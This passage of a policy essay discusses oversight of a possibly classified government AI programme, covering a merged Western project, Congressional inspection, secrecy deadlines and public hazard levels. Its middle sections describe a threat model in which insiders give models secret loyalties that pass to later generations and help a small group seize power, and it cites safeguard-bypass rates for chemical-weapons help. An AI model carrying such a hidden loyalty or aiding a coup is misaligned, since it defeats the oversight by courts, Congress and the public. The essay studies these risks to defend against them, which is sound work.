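The checks matter more if the government merges the laboratories into one project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, examined such a merger in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They concluded, without great confidence, that it would probably make things worse. It would end the race among Western companies but might make China race harder. A single project would have fewer sites to defend but would attract more determined spies, and governments could help several companies improve their security without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson worried more about the concentration of power. Competing companies limit one another, and customers can go elsewhere. A single project would have no Western rival with comparable AI, and its leaders could decide who else got to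 use it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a lack of accountability could end in a coup. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers who will obey and officials who will keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems can do these jobs, a leader needs far fewer people.

The researchers identify three dangers. A head of state could openly build AI systems that obey only him or her. Someone inside a laboratory could give a model a secret loyalty, which might pass to later models if each generation of AI helps to build the next. A few people could have exclusive access to far better AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons. Classification would make all of this easier to hide, and a small team might miss a secret loyalty or might have planted it.

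Aschenbrenner thinks leaving superintelligence to private companies is more dangerous than putting it under government control. An elected president answers to voters, Congress and the courts, whereas the head of an AI company is not elected. American institutions have also controlled nuclear weapons for decades without a coup. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said her board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She and Tasha McCauley, another former director, concluded that even a company designed for the public good can't be relied on to govern itself.

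Their experience is good evidence for regulating AI companies, but it doesn't show that a secret government project would be safer. Voters can punish a president only for what they find out, and Congress may hear about a classified programme mainly from the people running it. Nuclear weapons are also a limited comparison, because a president can't use a warhead to replace a police force or a ministry. A government that let courts, states and journalists examine its AI programme would have a strong claim to be more answerable than a company, but it gives up much of that claim if it classifies the programme.

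### Keeping control democratic

Congress could reduce these dangers by giving cleared staff the right to inspect the programme themselves instead of relying on briefings. Between 2009 and 2014, Senate intelligence committee staff read more than six million pages of CIA records on the interrogation of terrorism suspects and found that the agency had repeatedly misled Congress. While they worked, CIA employees improperly searched their computer files. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages after months of argument over redactions, but the full report remains secret. Overseers of an AI programme would need engineers who could run the models and inspect the training code, as well as their own computers that the programme could not access.

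Such staff would be another possible source of leaks. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost part of a secret history of the hydrogen bomb, prepared by the Joint Committee's staff, on a night train to Washington.

An inspector could work inside the programme full time, but the President should not be able to dismiss them at will. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 inspectors general at once. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Congress could instead appoint someone like the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office, serves for 15 years and can lose the job only through action by Congress. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so this inspector could report a danger but not order the programme to stop.

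Secrecy could also end on a fixed date. The Moynihan Commission wanted secrets to expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them, and to become public after 30 unless officials could show that release would harm a person or current operations. Both periods are far too long for AI. A training method might stay secret for one year unless a named official renewed the order and told Congress why. Incident reports should have a shorter limit, because the public may need them before the next model is ready. The Senate's rules have let it vote to publish classified information over the President's objection since 1976, which would be useful if officials kept renewing orders out of habit.

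Davidson and his colleagues would also give several institutions access to the most capable AI, so that Congress and the courts would not rely on weaker systems than the officials they supervise. They want laboratories to audit models for hidden loyalties and to train the models to refuse to help with a coup. A secret programme could claim to have done both, so cleared inspectors would have to repeat the tests.

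The public could still learn roughly what the models can do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes test results for individual models but keeps the test questions private. In November, it reported that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. A government could publish similar figures for a secret model, perhaps in broad ranges if an exact score would help an attacker.

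*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, has some of this openness, but it is unsigned, so readers can't tell whose interests it reflects. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires, and publish the scale within six months. By contrast, Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to release details of its testing framework. The proposal's scale would require stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, without making the research secret as Arnold's three levels increasingly would.

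The proposal includes no commitment to publish each model's level, so people would know what a company had to do at the highest level but not which models had reached it. Publishing the levels would let a state, a customer or an investor ask why a model had weaker protection than its level required, without revealing how the developer had trained it.

Under the proposal, federal examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. Its models are bank supervision and nuclear power regulation, which differ greatly in how much they disclose to the public. Bank examiners' ratings are confidential, and a bank may not reveal its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its safety inspection reports but withholds details of how plants guard against attack. An AI programme could follow the nuclear practice even if much of its research stayed secret.

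Most of these designs need legislation, and Trump could veto it. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports to Congress might win that much support. He also suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass.
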